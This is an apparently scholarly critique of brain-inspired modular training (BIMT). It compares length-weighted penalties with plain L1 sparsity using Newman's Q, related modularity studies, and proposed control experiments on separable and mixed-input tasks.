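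The paper doesn't explain why length weighting helps with pruning, but one possible reason is that it breaks ties. Suppose a neuron needs a total weight of 2 on a signal that two neurons in the layer below both carry. An L1 penalty is the same whether the neuron puts a weight of 1 on each connection or a weight of 2 on one. If the connections have lengths of 0.1 and 0.6, splitting the weight adds 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 to the length-weighted penalty, while using only the nearer neuron adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. This difference pushes training toward dropping the longer connection.

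This is the best evidence in the paper that length adds something to L1, because it compares losses at equal numbers of parameters. It is still only one small task, and the L1 curve comes from a single penalty strength. A stronger or weaker L1 penalty might have matched BIMT. The result also complicates the case for modules. If length weighting leaves networks that work with fewer connections, their higher modularity could be a side effect of sparsity. (Nainani later repeated the five-way comparison on handwritten digits.)

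### Newman's Q on eight tasks

The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* gives Newman's Q for networks trained with no penalty, with L1 and with BIMT, averaged over five random seeds. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows what share of BIMT's increase in Q over no penalty is achieved by L1 alone.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Share of the rise with L1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
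| Independence | 0.207 ± 0.025 | 0.512 ± 0.042 | 0.581 ± 0.042 | 82% |
| Feature sharing | 0.151 ± 0.015 | 0.456 ± 0.035 | 0.543 ± 0.063 | 78% |
| Composition | 0.145 ± 0.023 | 0.328 ± 0.027 | 0.392 ± 0.021 | 74% |
| Two crescents | 0.291 ± 0.032 | 0.289 ± 0.016 | 0.338 ± 0.039 | none |
| Modular addition | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.027 | 71% |
| Permutations | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.371 ± 0.031 | 0.634 ± 0.043 | 48% |
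| Slope from one example | 0.085 ± 0.014 | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.161 ± 0.013 | none |
| Digits | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.238 ± 0.021 | 16% |

On modular addition, Q rises by 0.341 with BIMT and by 0.241 with L1, or 71% as much. L1 produces about three quarters of BIMT's rise on the three formulas, half of it on permutations, and little or none of it on the other three tasks.

BIMT has the highest average on all eight tasks. If BIMT and L1 were equally likely to score higher on each task, BIMT would score higher on all eight only once in 256 times, so the difference is probably real. It is less certain on individual tasks, and the ranges for L1 and BIMT overlap on independence, feature sharing and the two crescents. On each of these tasks, chance would produce a difference as large as the reported one about 3% of the time if the ± figures are standard deviations, and more than a quarter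 of the time if they are standard errors. The paper doesn't specify which they are.

### Why Q can exceed 0.5 with two modules

On the independence task, the connectivity graph shows two separate halves. A division into two groups can't have a Q above 0.5, yet BIMT averages 0.581 and even L1 averages 0.512. So the program that calculated the score must have divided at least some of these networks into three or more groups, not just the two halves visible in the graph.

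An idealized version of the network shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the four inputs has its own path through both hidden layers to its output, and all connections have equal weight. Each half is then a chain of seven neurons and six connections, with an input at each end and the output in the middle. Treating each half as one group gives a Q of 0.5. Now cut each chain next to its output, which separates the path of one input from the rest of that half. Ten of the 12 connections still lie inside groups. Of the 24 connection ends, two of the groups have five each and the other two have seven each, so

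Q = 10/12 − 2(5/24)² − 2(7/24)² ≈ 0.58

The close match with 0.581 is probably a coincidence, since the real weights are unequal. But the example shows that Q can rise when the wiring inside a module gets sparser. Two halves that were just as separate but densely wired inside would score 0.5. BIMT's lead over L1 on this task may therefore have nothing to do with how well it separates the two halves.

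Sparsity can also raise Q by chance. The paper doesn't compare its networks with random ones, but the random-network formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much extra sparsity could explain BIMT's lead.

In this formula, Q is proportional to the number of connections per node raised to the power −2/3. On modular addition, BIMT's score is 1.23 times L1's. Since 1.23 to the power 3/2 is about 1.36, a random network would raise its Q by the same factor if it lost 27% of its connections. The same calculation gives 17% for independence, 23% for feature sharing and composition, 21% for the crescents, 55% for permutations, 63% for the transformer's slope task and 73% for digits. These figures are rough because the trained networks are layered and their weights are unequal. They suggest that a modest difference in sparsity could explain the gap on half of the tasks or more, but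 that the last three would need a large one.

### Equal penalty strength is not equal sparsity

How much sparser the BIMT networks were than the L1 networks depends partly on the strength of the L1 penalty. The paper defines plain L1 as BIMT with A = 0 but doesn't give the λ or the connection length it used for the L1 networks in the table.

If the only change was setting A to zero, every connection had the length y\*. At the same λ, BIMT's average penalty would then be nearly eight times L1's on the formulas, as calculated earlier, but only about 2.3 times L1's on modular addition and permutations, where y\* is larger. With this larger penalty, BIMT would probably delete more connections than L1, whatever their arrangement.

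An ordinary L1 penalty treats every connection as having length 1. Compared with L1, BIMT penalizes connections shorter than 1 less and longer ones more. By the formulas, a vertical connection gets a tenth of the L1 penalty, and the longest gets about twice the L1 penalty. About 70% of the connections between randomly placed neurons are shorter than 1. In the earlier example with λ = 0.01, L1 would lower every remaining weight by 0.01, while BIMT would lower a vertical one by only 0.001. BIMT could therefore delete long connections at least as readily as L1 and still fit the data better with its short ones.

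L1's reported losses on feature sharing and composition are about a seventh of BIMT's, as one would expect if its penalty were weaker. In the five-way comparison, L1's loss is higher than BIMT's, which is easier to explain if its connections had length 1. The two comparisons may have used different versions of L1.

The paper lacks a comparison with L1 networks that have as many connections as the BIMT networks and an equally low loss. This would require training L1 networks at many values of λ, pruning each to several sizes, and keeping those that match a BIMT network in both connection count and loss. The pruning curves already contain these two numbers, so the only additional step would be calculating Q at points along them. For the classification tasks, the match should use training loss instead of accuracy, because two networks with 100% accuracy can differ in how clearly they favor the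 right answer.

If the matched L1 networks had the same Q as BIMT, length weighting would be a good way to make networks sparse but would not make them more modular than L1 does. If they had a lower Q, length weighting would add modularity beyond what sparsity produces. It is also possible that no L1 network could match BIMT's size and loss. In that case, length weighting would prune better, but Q alone could not show whether it also improved modularity. The work on the recurrent version of BIMT examines the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but the eight-task comparison does not.

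### Modules without positions

Other researchers have produced modules, or something close to them, in networks whose neurons have no positions. Their work tests whether a length penalty is necessary for modules to form, but not whether it helps.

*Clustering units in neural networks* found that L1 had only a weak effect. This early result was discouraging, but it isn't strong evidence against sparsity, because the L1 and squared-weight penalties left the study's digit-recognition networks similarly sparse, and it isn't clear that recognizing digits has a modular solution. Dropout had a large effect, mostly because it made neurons into near-copies of one another and the score counted each set of copies as a group, rather than because the neurons divided up the work.

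Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network on a task with obvious parts. The network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input. During training, they added random noise to the neurons' activity. The wiring stayed mixed when the noise had the same average size everywhere. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, the network split into four groups, one for each function.

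Noise has this effect because each connection passes on the noise of its source neuron. A network that mixes the four signals and then cancels the unwanted ones works only if the cancellation is exact, and noise prevents that. Qian and colleagues also derived a penalty that has the same effect without noise. It sums, over all connections, the squared weight times the squared activity of the source neuron. This penalty doesn't include distance, so modules can form on a separable task without a length penalty. Stronger noise produced clearer modules but a higher loss, a trade-off similar to BIMT's.

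One of their experiments counts against the idea that sparsity alone produces modules. They trained a small linear network, with no activation function, to copy four inputs to four outputs through 32 hidden neurons. Training with an L1 penalty made the wiring sparse but not modular, even though the task splits into four independent parts. A penalty that combined L1 on the incoming weights with the squares of the outgoing weights did produce modules.

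L1's failure here is surprising because the penalty itself favors separate paths. In a version with two inputs and two hidden neurons, separate paths need four weights of 1, for a total of 4. The network could instead carry the sum of the inputs in one hidden neuron and the difference in the other. With input weights of size a, the output weights must have size 1/(2a), so the total is 4a + 2/a, which is at least about 5.7. The failure may therefore come from training that got stuck in a solution that mixes the inputs, or from how the researchers detected modules. In their deeper networks, L1 made the wiring so sparse that their count of groups became unstable.

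A newer study, *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026), found the opposite. Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to do five calculations at once on two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each calculation had its own set of outputs. The neurons had no positions, and the penalty was L1 with a strength of 0, 1, 5 or 10.

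To find out what each weight did, they set it to zero and measured how much each of the five answers changed, or in some experiments estimated the change from gradients. They scored how specialized the important weights were. A weight that affects all five answers equally scores 0, one that affects only two equally scores 0.375, and one that affects only one scores 1. The table gives the median scores over 30 runs for the weights leading into the last hidden layer.

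| L1 strength | Specialization score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.874 |

Without a penalty, an important weight in this layer typically affected several calculations. With a penalty strength of 5, it typically had most of its effect on a single calculation. A squared-weight penalty of the same strength produced much less specialization, so shrinking the weights without removing them was not enough. The first hidden layer stayed largely shared at every strength. Specialization is probably easiest near the outputs because each calculation has its own output.

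Shi and colleagues also set all weights to zero except those that mattered most for one calculation. These smaller networks still did that calculation well and did the others less well. The researchers could connect the parts for addition and multiplication to calculate a(a + b) without further training. So a plain sparsity penalty can produce groups of weights with partly separate functions, which is closer than a high Q to what an interpretability researcher needs. But the study included no networks with a length penalty, and its specialization score is not Q, so it can't show whether penalizing length would have added anything.

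The largest networks in this line of research come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited how many neurons could be active at once.

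They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They replaced the activity of every neuron outside the circuit with its average value and checked that the model could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well, so the smaller circuits can't be a result of a less capable model. Equal loss is half of the matching that the BIMT comparison lacks.

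However, a small circuit is not necessarily a module. The circuit for closing strings uses nine connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their wiring serves some other purpose. Gao and colleagues showed that damaging a circuit severely impairs its own task, but a double dissociation would also require the network to still perform its other tasks.

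Sparser models predict code less well. Larger models reduce this problem, but the team found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Sparsity can therefore make a language model much easier to interpret, even without geometry.

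The same technique would make it easier to test BIMT fairly. It fixes the number of nonzero weights exactly, so one could train two equally sparse networks, one with a length penalty and one without, and compare their modules at the same loss.

### The evidence on each task

There is little reason to think that length matters for independence. L1 achieves 82% of BIMT's rise in Q with about the same loss, and thinner wiring inside the two halves could explain the rest.

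On the feature-sharing task, L1 triples Q and leaves the loss almost unchanged. BIMT raises Q by a further 0.087 over L1, but its loss is nearly seven times as high. On the composition task, BIMT raises Q by 0.064 over L1, again with about seven times the loss. A stronger L1 penalty would also raise the loss, and it might raise Q as much as BIMT does. Without a comparison with a stronger L1 penalty, the results don't show that penalizing length adds modules on either task.

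On the two crescents and the transformer's slope task, Q was the same with L1 as with no penalty. On the slope task L1 didn't raise the loss either, so the penalty may have been too weak to change the network much. These results don't rule out that sparsity can increase modularity on the two tasks. BIMT raises Q only slightly on the crescents. On the slope task it nearly doubles Q, but only to 0.161, and its loss is 2.5 times L1's.

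The digit results are better evidence that penalizing length raises Q. BIMT's Q is more than twice L1's, with nearly the same accuracy, and a random network would have to lose almost three quarters of its connections for its Q to rise as much. But the input pixels have fixed places in a picture, so the length penalty may only have made the wiring more like a grid. A ten-by-ten grid in which each node connects only to its neighbors has a Q of about 0.59, according to another formula from Guimerà and colleagues.

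Modular addition shows a clearer gap between the two methods than the formulas do, although both methods reach 100% accuracy on it. L1 still achieves 71% of the rise, and having about a quarter fewer connections could plausibly account for the rest.

The evidence that length helps is strongest on permutations. BIMT raises Q from L1's 0.371 to 0.634, the largest gain in the table, again with 100% accuracy for both methods. Unequal penalties are also a less likely explanation here than on the formulas, since BIMT's average penalty is at most about 2.3 times L1's if both used the same λ. The main weakness in this evidence is that the network looks like a tree. For a tree with S nodes, Guimerà and colleagues' formula gives a Q of 1 − 2/√S, which reaches 0.63 with only 30 nodes. The permutation network has 42 nodes in its 24 outputs and two sets of nine active embedding neurons alone. An L1 network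 pruned until it was equally tree-like might therefore score just as high.

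## Whether the modules come from the tasks

The BIMT network for the independence task splits into two halves, but the formula was already known to have two parts, so the split may come from the task rather than the method. Researchers have faced versions of this problem since the late 1980s, mostly on two benchmark tasks.

### What and where

Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, traces the older benchmark to Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn in 1989. A network receives a grid of 5 × 5 pixels containing one of nine small patterns in one of nine positions. It has to identify the pattern ("what") and its position ("where"), two jobs that separate pathways in the brain were thought to handle. Both answers depend on the same 25 pixels, whereas in the independence task the inputs are already divided between the jobs. Rueckl and colleagues got networks to learn better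 by dividing the hidden neurons between the two jobs in advance. The best division gave 14 neurons to "what", the harder job, and four to "where".

Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, looked for a way to make such divisions develop during learning. They biased their networks toward short-range connections and reported that the networks tended to break tasks into subtasks. Later papers describe this bias differently. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) describes it as a learning algorithm that minimized connection length as well as error. *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) describes it as a rule that made connections more likely between nearby neurons.

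On either description, Jacobs and Jordan's work weakens one of BIMT's claims to novelty. *Seeing Is Believing* calls its length-weighted penalty a novel contribution and doesn't cite them, although the idea of favoring short connections in a learning network was three decades old. The abstract claims more narrowly to be the first to combine connection costs with gradient descent for interpretability. That is easier to defend, because Jacobs and Jordan wanted to explain how brains develop modules, not to make networks readable.

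Di Ferdinando and colleagues had earlier raised a doubt like the one about BIMT's tasks. They criticized Jacobs and Jordan's model, in which the neurons had fixed positions that favored separate modules for "what" and "where", because the modules emerged "because of decisions taken by the researcher, not truly spontaneously". The objection applies only partly to BIMT, since its neurons can swap places during training, but the researcher still chooses the task.

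Even on a single task, whether modules appear depends on how the network learns and how it is laid out in space. Bullinaria reports that simulated evolution favored modular networks for the "what" and "where" task when they learned by minimizing squared error. Non-modular networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, did even better. In another simulation, where connections grew along chemical gradients, modules appeared only after the researchers limited connection length and moved the two groups of outputs far enough apart.

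### The artificial retina

The other benchmark is a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns in each half count as objects, and a network has to classify whether both halves contain one. Its single output depends on all eight pixels, but a network can process each half separately and then combine the two results.

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon trained networks on this task by simulated evolution, which copies the best-performing networks most often and randomly mutates the copies. The networks became modular when the goal kept changing between combinations of the same subproblems, such as detecting objects on both sides or on at least one side, but not when the goal stayed fixed.

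Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and added a connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. They ran evolution 50 times with the cost and 50 times without it, for 25,000 generations each.

| | Performance only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
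| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The task was the same in both columns, so its structure alone can't explain the difference. A further search found perfect networks at many combinations of connection cost and modularity, so selection for performance doesn't favor the modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost, however, are highly modular.

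Their control experiments make it less clear that length mattered. Penalizing the number of connections, whatever their length, gave similar results. Shuffling the positions of the inputs, so that left and right pixels were no longer on different sides, lowered the median Q only to 0.35, not a significant drop. This suggests that the modules did not depend on a helpful layout. Hidden neurons had no fixed positions, because the program moved them to the positions with the least wiring before calculating the penalty. BIMT's swaps are an approximate version of the same step for networks that learn by gradient descent.

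The cost also raised Q on a task with no separate parts, determining whether any four pixels were on, though less than on the retina task. An increase in Q therefore doesn't prove that a task has modules. It is better to check whether the groups match the parts of the problem, as Clune and colleagues did.

### BIMT's tasks in order of separability

The eight tasks in *Seeing Is Believing* differ in how much separability the authors built in. The table sorts the tasks by their built-in separability and ranks the networks' average Q under each training method, with 1 as the most modular.

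| Built-in structure | Task | Q with BIMT | Rank with BIMT | Rank with L1 | Rank with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint inputs | Independence | 0.581 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared features | Feature sharing | 0.543 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| One intermediate quantity | Composition | 0.392 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| None obvious | Two crescents | 0.338 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| None obvious | Digits | 0.238 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
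| None obvious | Slope from one example | 0.161 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Hidden in the algebra | Modular addition | 0.535 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden in the algebra | Permutations | 0.634 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Some of these labels are debatable. The composition task also has a separable first stage, because a network can square x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄ independently before adding them. The slope w could count as an intermediate quantity, though a network can get the right answer without calculating it.

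Among the six tasks other than the two algebraic ones, the BIMT scores fall as the built-in separability falls. If separability made no difference, the three formulas would have only a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places. The connectivity graphs appear to show the same pattern.

BIMT raises every score, but the tasks rank in almost the same order as under L1. Only permutations changes position relative to the other seven. How modular a network becomes thus seems to depend mostly on the task and on the network size and settings that go with it.

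Without a penalty, the ranking changes and the crescents come first. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ in size, but they suggest that a task's structure shows up in the wiring only after training has removed many connections.

The algebraic tasks are the best evidence that BIMT can find modules nobody built in, since nothing in the inputs to modular addition indicates the three modules. But neurons also formed groups in the ordinary transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, so the division into modules probably comes from the mathematics of the task.

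### A separable task is not enough

It is reasonable to test BIMT first on tasks whose structure is already known, because a method that missed the two halves of the independence task would be useless on harder problems. Finding the halves is meaningful only if ordinary training fails to produce them, and there is good evidence that it does fail.

*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) notes that evolution on the retina task tends to produce non-modular networks, even though they could benefit from dividing the task. The same is true of networks trained by gradient descent. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (*Neural Sculpting*, 2023) used a task with four binary inputs and four outputs. Two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two depend only on the last two inputs. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, they multiplied the sizes of the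 weights along each path from the input to the output and added up the products.

Networks of nine sizes were trained to perfect accuracy. Only those with a single hidden layer had measurably weaker paths between unrelated inputs and outputs than between related ones. The networks with two or three hidden layers did not, and since their answers were still right, the effects of the unwanted paths must have largely canceled.

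*Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) helps explain why with a simple case, networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. If B is the first weight matrix and A the second, the network multiplies its input by AB. If each output should copy its own input, AB must be the identity matrix, so any invertible A works as long as B is its inverse. Almost all of these pairs mix every input with every other and then undo the mixing, and only a vanishing fraction are modular.

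Friedlander and colleagues evolved networks without any connection cost. The networks became modular when mutations multiplied the weights by random numbers, but not when mutations added random numbers to them. Under multiplication, a weight near zero tends to stay near zero. The modules therefore depended on both a task that could be divided and a pressure toward zero weights.

This supports giving a training method some credit, but not neuron positions in particular. Patil and colleagues recovered the division by pruning alone. They trained a network, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest for as long as the network could regain its original accuracy. This significantly weakened the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs.

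For larger tasks, they first removed unneeded neurons and then unneeded weights. In an image version of the independence task, networks had to label two handwritten digits placed side by side. In 33 of 36 runs, the pruned network consisted of two completely separate modules, even though its neurons had no positions in space.

Pruning identified the parts of a task less often when two subfunctions shared more of their inputs. Removing only weights also worked less well for intermediate results that several outputs reuse, if those results depended on many inputs. BIMT found exactly three shared features in its feature-sharing task, but each was the square of a single input, which is an easier case. Patil and colleagues also tested a function with no separable or reused parts, to check whether their procedure would report modules that weren't there. The BIMT paper has no task designed for that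 purpose.

### Which combinations of inputs occur

Even when a formula has separate parts, the training data can lead a network to mix them. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a network gives each variable its own neurons. In their model, neurons can't have negative activity, and the network keeps its activity and weights as small as possible.

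Suppose s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated variables that average zero and range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, each need a constant of 1 to stay at or above zero. A mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b, needs b = 2 if both variables can reach −1 together. Each constant adds its square to the energy, so mixing adds 2² = 4 and separation adds 1² + 1² = 2. If the two lowest values never occur together and s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs only b = 1.2. This adds 1.44, so mixing then uses less energy than separation.

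The corners of the data therefore matter most. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this on a nonlinear version of the "what" and "where" task. The hidden neurons separated the two variables when all combinations were equally common, but only if the network had the limits on activity and energy. Removing combinations at the corners made individual neurons respond to both variables, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not.

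BIMT's formula tasks draw each input independently between −1 and 1, so the data cover every corner of the input range. In the theory, this is the most favorable case for separation, although BIMT penalizes only weights and biases, not activity, and SiLU allows slightly negative values. A quick test would be to retrain BIMT on the independence task with some corners removed from the data. The formula would still have two separate parts, but the data would look more like real measurements, in which extreme values of different variables may never occur together.

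The small number of inputs may also help modules form. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that networks developed modules for complex behavior, such as responses that depend on context, only when their input was low-dimensional. These modules formed without anatomical constraints. The digit network takes hundreds of pixels as input and has a much lower Q than the networks for the formula tasks, which have three or four inputs, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

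### Mixing the inputs

A more decisive test would keep the two parts of the independence task but hide them from anyone looking at the inputs one at a time. *Seeing Is Believing* includes no such test. One way to do it is to rotate pairs of inputs by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2,  u₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

u₃ = (x₃ + x₄)/√2,  u₄ = (x₄ − x₃)/√2

The network receives only the four mixed inputs but has to produce the same outputs as before, which are now

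y₁ = (u₁ + u₂)²/2 + sin(π(u₃ + u₄)/√2)

y₂ = (u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄)³/(2√2)

Each output now depends on all four inputs, so the network can't split into separate modules from the input layer onward. It can still recover the original quantities in its first hidden layer and split into modules after that.

In both the mixed and unmixed runs, the original inputs should come from a normal distribution with the same spread for each input. Rotation doesn't change this distribution, so only the function differs between the runs. With BIMT's usual inputs, the rotation would turn the square range of each pair into a diamond and remove the corners.

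The mixing wouldn't change a penalty on squared weights, but it would change an L1 penalty. A weight of 1 on x₂ becomes two weights of about 0.71, whose squares still add up to 1 but whose absolute values add up to 1.41. L1 therefore favors functions that are simple in the coordinates the experimenter happened to choose.

BIMT has an even stronger preference for those coordinates. Before mixing, a hidden neuron that forms x₁ + x₃ needs two weights of 1, and swaps can put the two inputs next to each other. After mixing, it needs four weights of 0.71 that reach across all the inputs. Its incoming L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.8. With the layout settings for formulas, its connection penalty rises from 0.7 to at least 1.7, about 2.4 times as much. If BIMT still found the two parts after mixing, that would be much better evidence that the modules come from the task than the original split is.

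The linear networks of Friedlander and colleagues suggest that sparsity alone might not produce the modules reliably. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and its outputs are u₁ + u₂ and u₂ − u₁. In one solution, one hidden neuron calculates the sum and the other calculates the difference, and each connects only to its own output. In a second solution, each hidden neuron copies one input and connects to both outputs. Both solutions have six connections of size 1, so their L1 penalties are equal, but only the first has separate parts above the hidden layer. In the full task, the network has to add u₁ and u₂ before squaring the sum, which favors the first solution.

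The table shows what each explanation of BIMT's modules predicts for the mixed task. All comparisons with L1 use networks with the same number of weights and the same loss.

| Explanation | Wiring above the first hidden layer | Effect of removing one group |
|---|---|---|
| BIMT creates real modules | Two halves, one per output, more often than with L1 | Only one output suffers |
| Sparsity alone | Divides no more cleanly than with L1 | Same damage as in L1 |
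| Separable tasks | No consistent division with either method | Both outputs suffer |
| Layout | Tidier drawing than L1's, but no cleaner division | Same damage as in L1 |

The path measure from *Neural Sculpting* would score the wiring better than Q. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, it would compare the strength of its paths to y₁ and to y₂. If the network were really split into two halves, almost every active neuron in that layer would have strong paths to only one output.

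Repeating the experiment at smaller angles would also be useful. After a rotation of 5 degrees, x₂ equals 0.996u₂ + 0.087u₁, and a strong penalty may delete the small weight on u₁. The connectivity graph could then show two separate halves even though both outputs depend on all four inputs. The higher loss would be the only sign that the split came from simplifying the task.

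## Whether neurons with the same function end up together

Even if a network's modules come from its task, BIMT could still place each module's neurons side by side. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks and reported the "co-emergence" of anatomical and functional modularity. They have good evidence that neurons with similar functions end up close together, but it is much less clear that penalizing connection length affected the functions themselves.

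### Twenty tasks on a sheet of neurons

The network has 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid that fills a square with sides of length 1. At each time step, every hidden neuron receives the current input and the previous activity of all 400, including its own:

hₜ₊₁ = φ(Whₜ + Vuₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden activity at time t, uₜ the input, W the 160,000 weights between hidden neurons, V the input weights, b the biases and φ the activation function. Another set of weights maps the hidden activity to 17 outputs.

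The 20 tasks imitate experiments on monkeys and rodents. Each of two rings of 16 inputs presents a direction, one more input signals when to respond, and another 20 indicate which task to do. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Many tasks add a delay, so the network has to remember what it was shown. Because the tasks share steps like these, an efficient network could have one group of neurons for each step and reuse it across tasks.

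Training minimizes

ℓ = ℓᵖʳᵉᵈ + λ(Σ|w| + A·Σ d·|w|)

The first sum is an L1 penalty on all weights and biases. The second sum, which is weighted by length, covers only the weights between hidden neurons, so inputs and outputs don't affect where a neuron should go. The main experiment uses A = 1 and λ = 0.00001.

The published formula for the distance d in *Growing Brains* doesn't fit the grid. The neuron in row i and column j is at (i/20, j/20), so the distance between two neurons should be the number of rows plus columns between them, divided by 20. The formula instead divides by 20², or 400. That would put the two most distant neurons, which are 38 steps apart, at a distance of 0.095, yet the paper reports strong connections at a distance of about 0.6. The plotted results support dividing by 20, which gives distances up to 1.9.

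Anyone repeating the experiment needs the correct divisor for the distance d. If d is the number of steps divided by 20, the penalty on the longest connection is about 2.8 times the penalty on a connection between neighbors. If the program divided by 400 when it calculated the loss, the longest connection's penalty would be only 9% higher than that of a connection between neighbors. Length would then hardly affect the weights, and almost all the effect would come from the swaps.

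After training, about 100 important neurons remain, mostly in the middle of the grid. Strong connections are mostly short, but there is a second peak at a distance of 0.6, or 12 steps. The authors think this peak probably comes from connections between modules. That is plausible, but 12 steps is also the most common distance between two neurons on a 20 × 20 grid, so more large weights could occur there by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation if the important neurons form a compact patch, since the most common distance in a 10 × 10 patch is only six steps. Checking which clusters the 12-step connections join would help decide between the two explanations.

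### Measuring the layout

Neurons are grouped by function using their task variance, which is how much a neuron's activity varies across the different stimuli in a task. For example, a neuron that responds differently to different directions in a memory task has a high variance on that task. Each neuron has 20 task variances, which are scaled so that the largest is 1, and neurons with similar scaled variances form a functional cluster. A neuron counts as important if its unscaled variances add up to more than 0.001.

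Liu and colleagues then measure how compact the clusters are by the fraction of isolated neurons, those with none of their eight neighbors in the same cluster, and by the average cluster size. "Size" must mean how far a cluster spreads across the grid, because the comparison involves moving neurons, which can't change how many belong to each cluster. Lower values on both measures indicate a more orderly layout.

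Some neurons will have a neighbor from their own cluster by chance. Suppose 100 important neurons, divided equally among ten clusters, are placed at random in a 10 × 10 patch. A neuron away from the edge then has about a 45% chance of being isolated. To find out what chance would produce in the real networks, the authors shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times and calculated both measures each time.

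The BIMT network scored significantly lower than its shuffled copies on both measures, while networks trained with L1 or with no penalty scored within the range of their own shuffled copies. The result was similar when the hidden neurons were on a line instead of a grid and the second measure was the variance of positions within a cluster.

### The control that is missing

The L1 network would look random on these measures even if its wiring consisted of perfectly separate modules, because permutation symmetry leaves its neurons in random order.

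The BIMT result is more informative because the loss does not include task variance. Suppose four neurons sit in a row, one step apart, with functions A, B, A and B. If the two A neurons are connected to each other, and so are the two B neurons, each connection has length 2. Swapping the middle neurons gives A, A, B, B and halves the total length from 4 to 2. But if each A neuron connects only to a B neuron, the shortest wiring puts neurons with different functions next to each other. If all four connect equally, every order has the same total length. Shorter wiring therefore groups neurons by function only if connections tend to link neurons with the same function, and the compact clusters in the BIMT network are evidence that they do.

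An L1 network's connections may follow function just as closely as BIMT's. One could test this by training a network with L1, swapping its neurons afterward until no swap shortens the wiring, and measuring the clusters. If they are as compact as BIMT's, the length penalty isn't needed during training, and the two published networks differ only in how their neurons are arranged. If BIMT's clusters are still more compact, penalizing length during training must have changed the connections themselves.

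Rearranging a finished network is an established technique in neuroscience. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, rearranged the areas of a primate cortex in a computer model without changing the connections, and shortened the total wiring by up to 32%. They used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to reach a better one later. Simulated annealing would suit the L1 control, since BIMT's own swaps can get stuck.

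### Clusters without connections

Task variance also has a problem, which two of the four *Growing Brains* authors had helped to discover. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks on the same 20 tasks but allowed connections only between neurons within a fixed distance. When that distance was zero, each neuron connected only to itself. This network learned the tasks faster than a fully connected network with the same number of neurons, and ended up performing just as well.

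They could do this because the tasks require memory but little other computation over time. A neuron with a self-connection of strength 1 keeps its previous value and adds each new input to it, while one with a strength near zero loses its value almost at once. The trained network had both kinds. Removing the neurons with near-zero self-connections did no harm, but removing the others reduced performance to chance on every task except two that don't need memory.

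Even so, the disconnected neurons formed 12 clusters when grouped by task variance. They couldn't have been working together as modules, since no hidden neuron received input from another. Khona and colleagues traced the clusters to the input weights. Related tasks send similar signals to the hidden neurons, and neurons with similar input weights respond alike.

This doesn't account for the layout of the BIMT network. If its hidden neurons had only self-connections, every arrangement would have the same wiring length, so the swaps would not tend to put similar neurons together. Some connections between neurons must therefore have influenced the swaps. But the 20 tasks don't require such connections, so they may contribute little to the network's answers. One could test this by deleting every connection between different hidden neurons in the trained BIMT network and checking whether it can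 still do the tasks.

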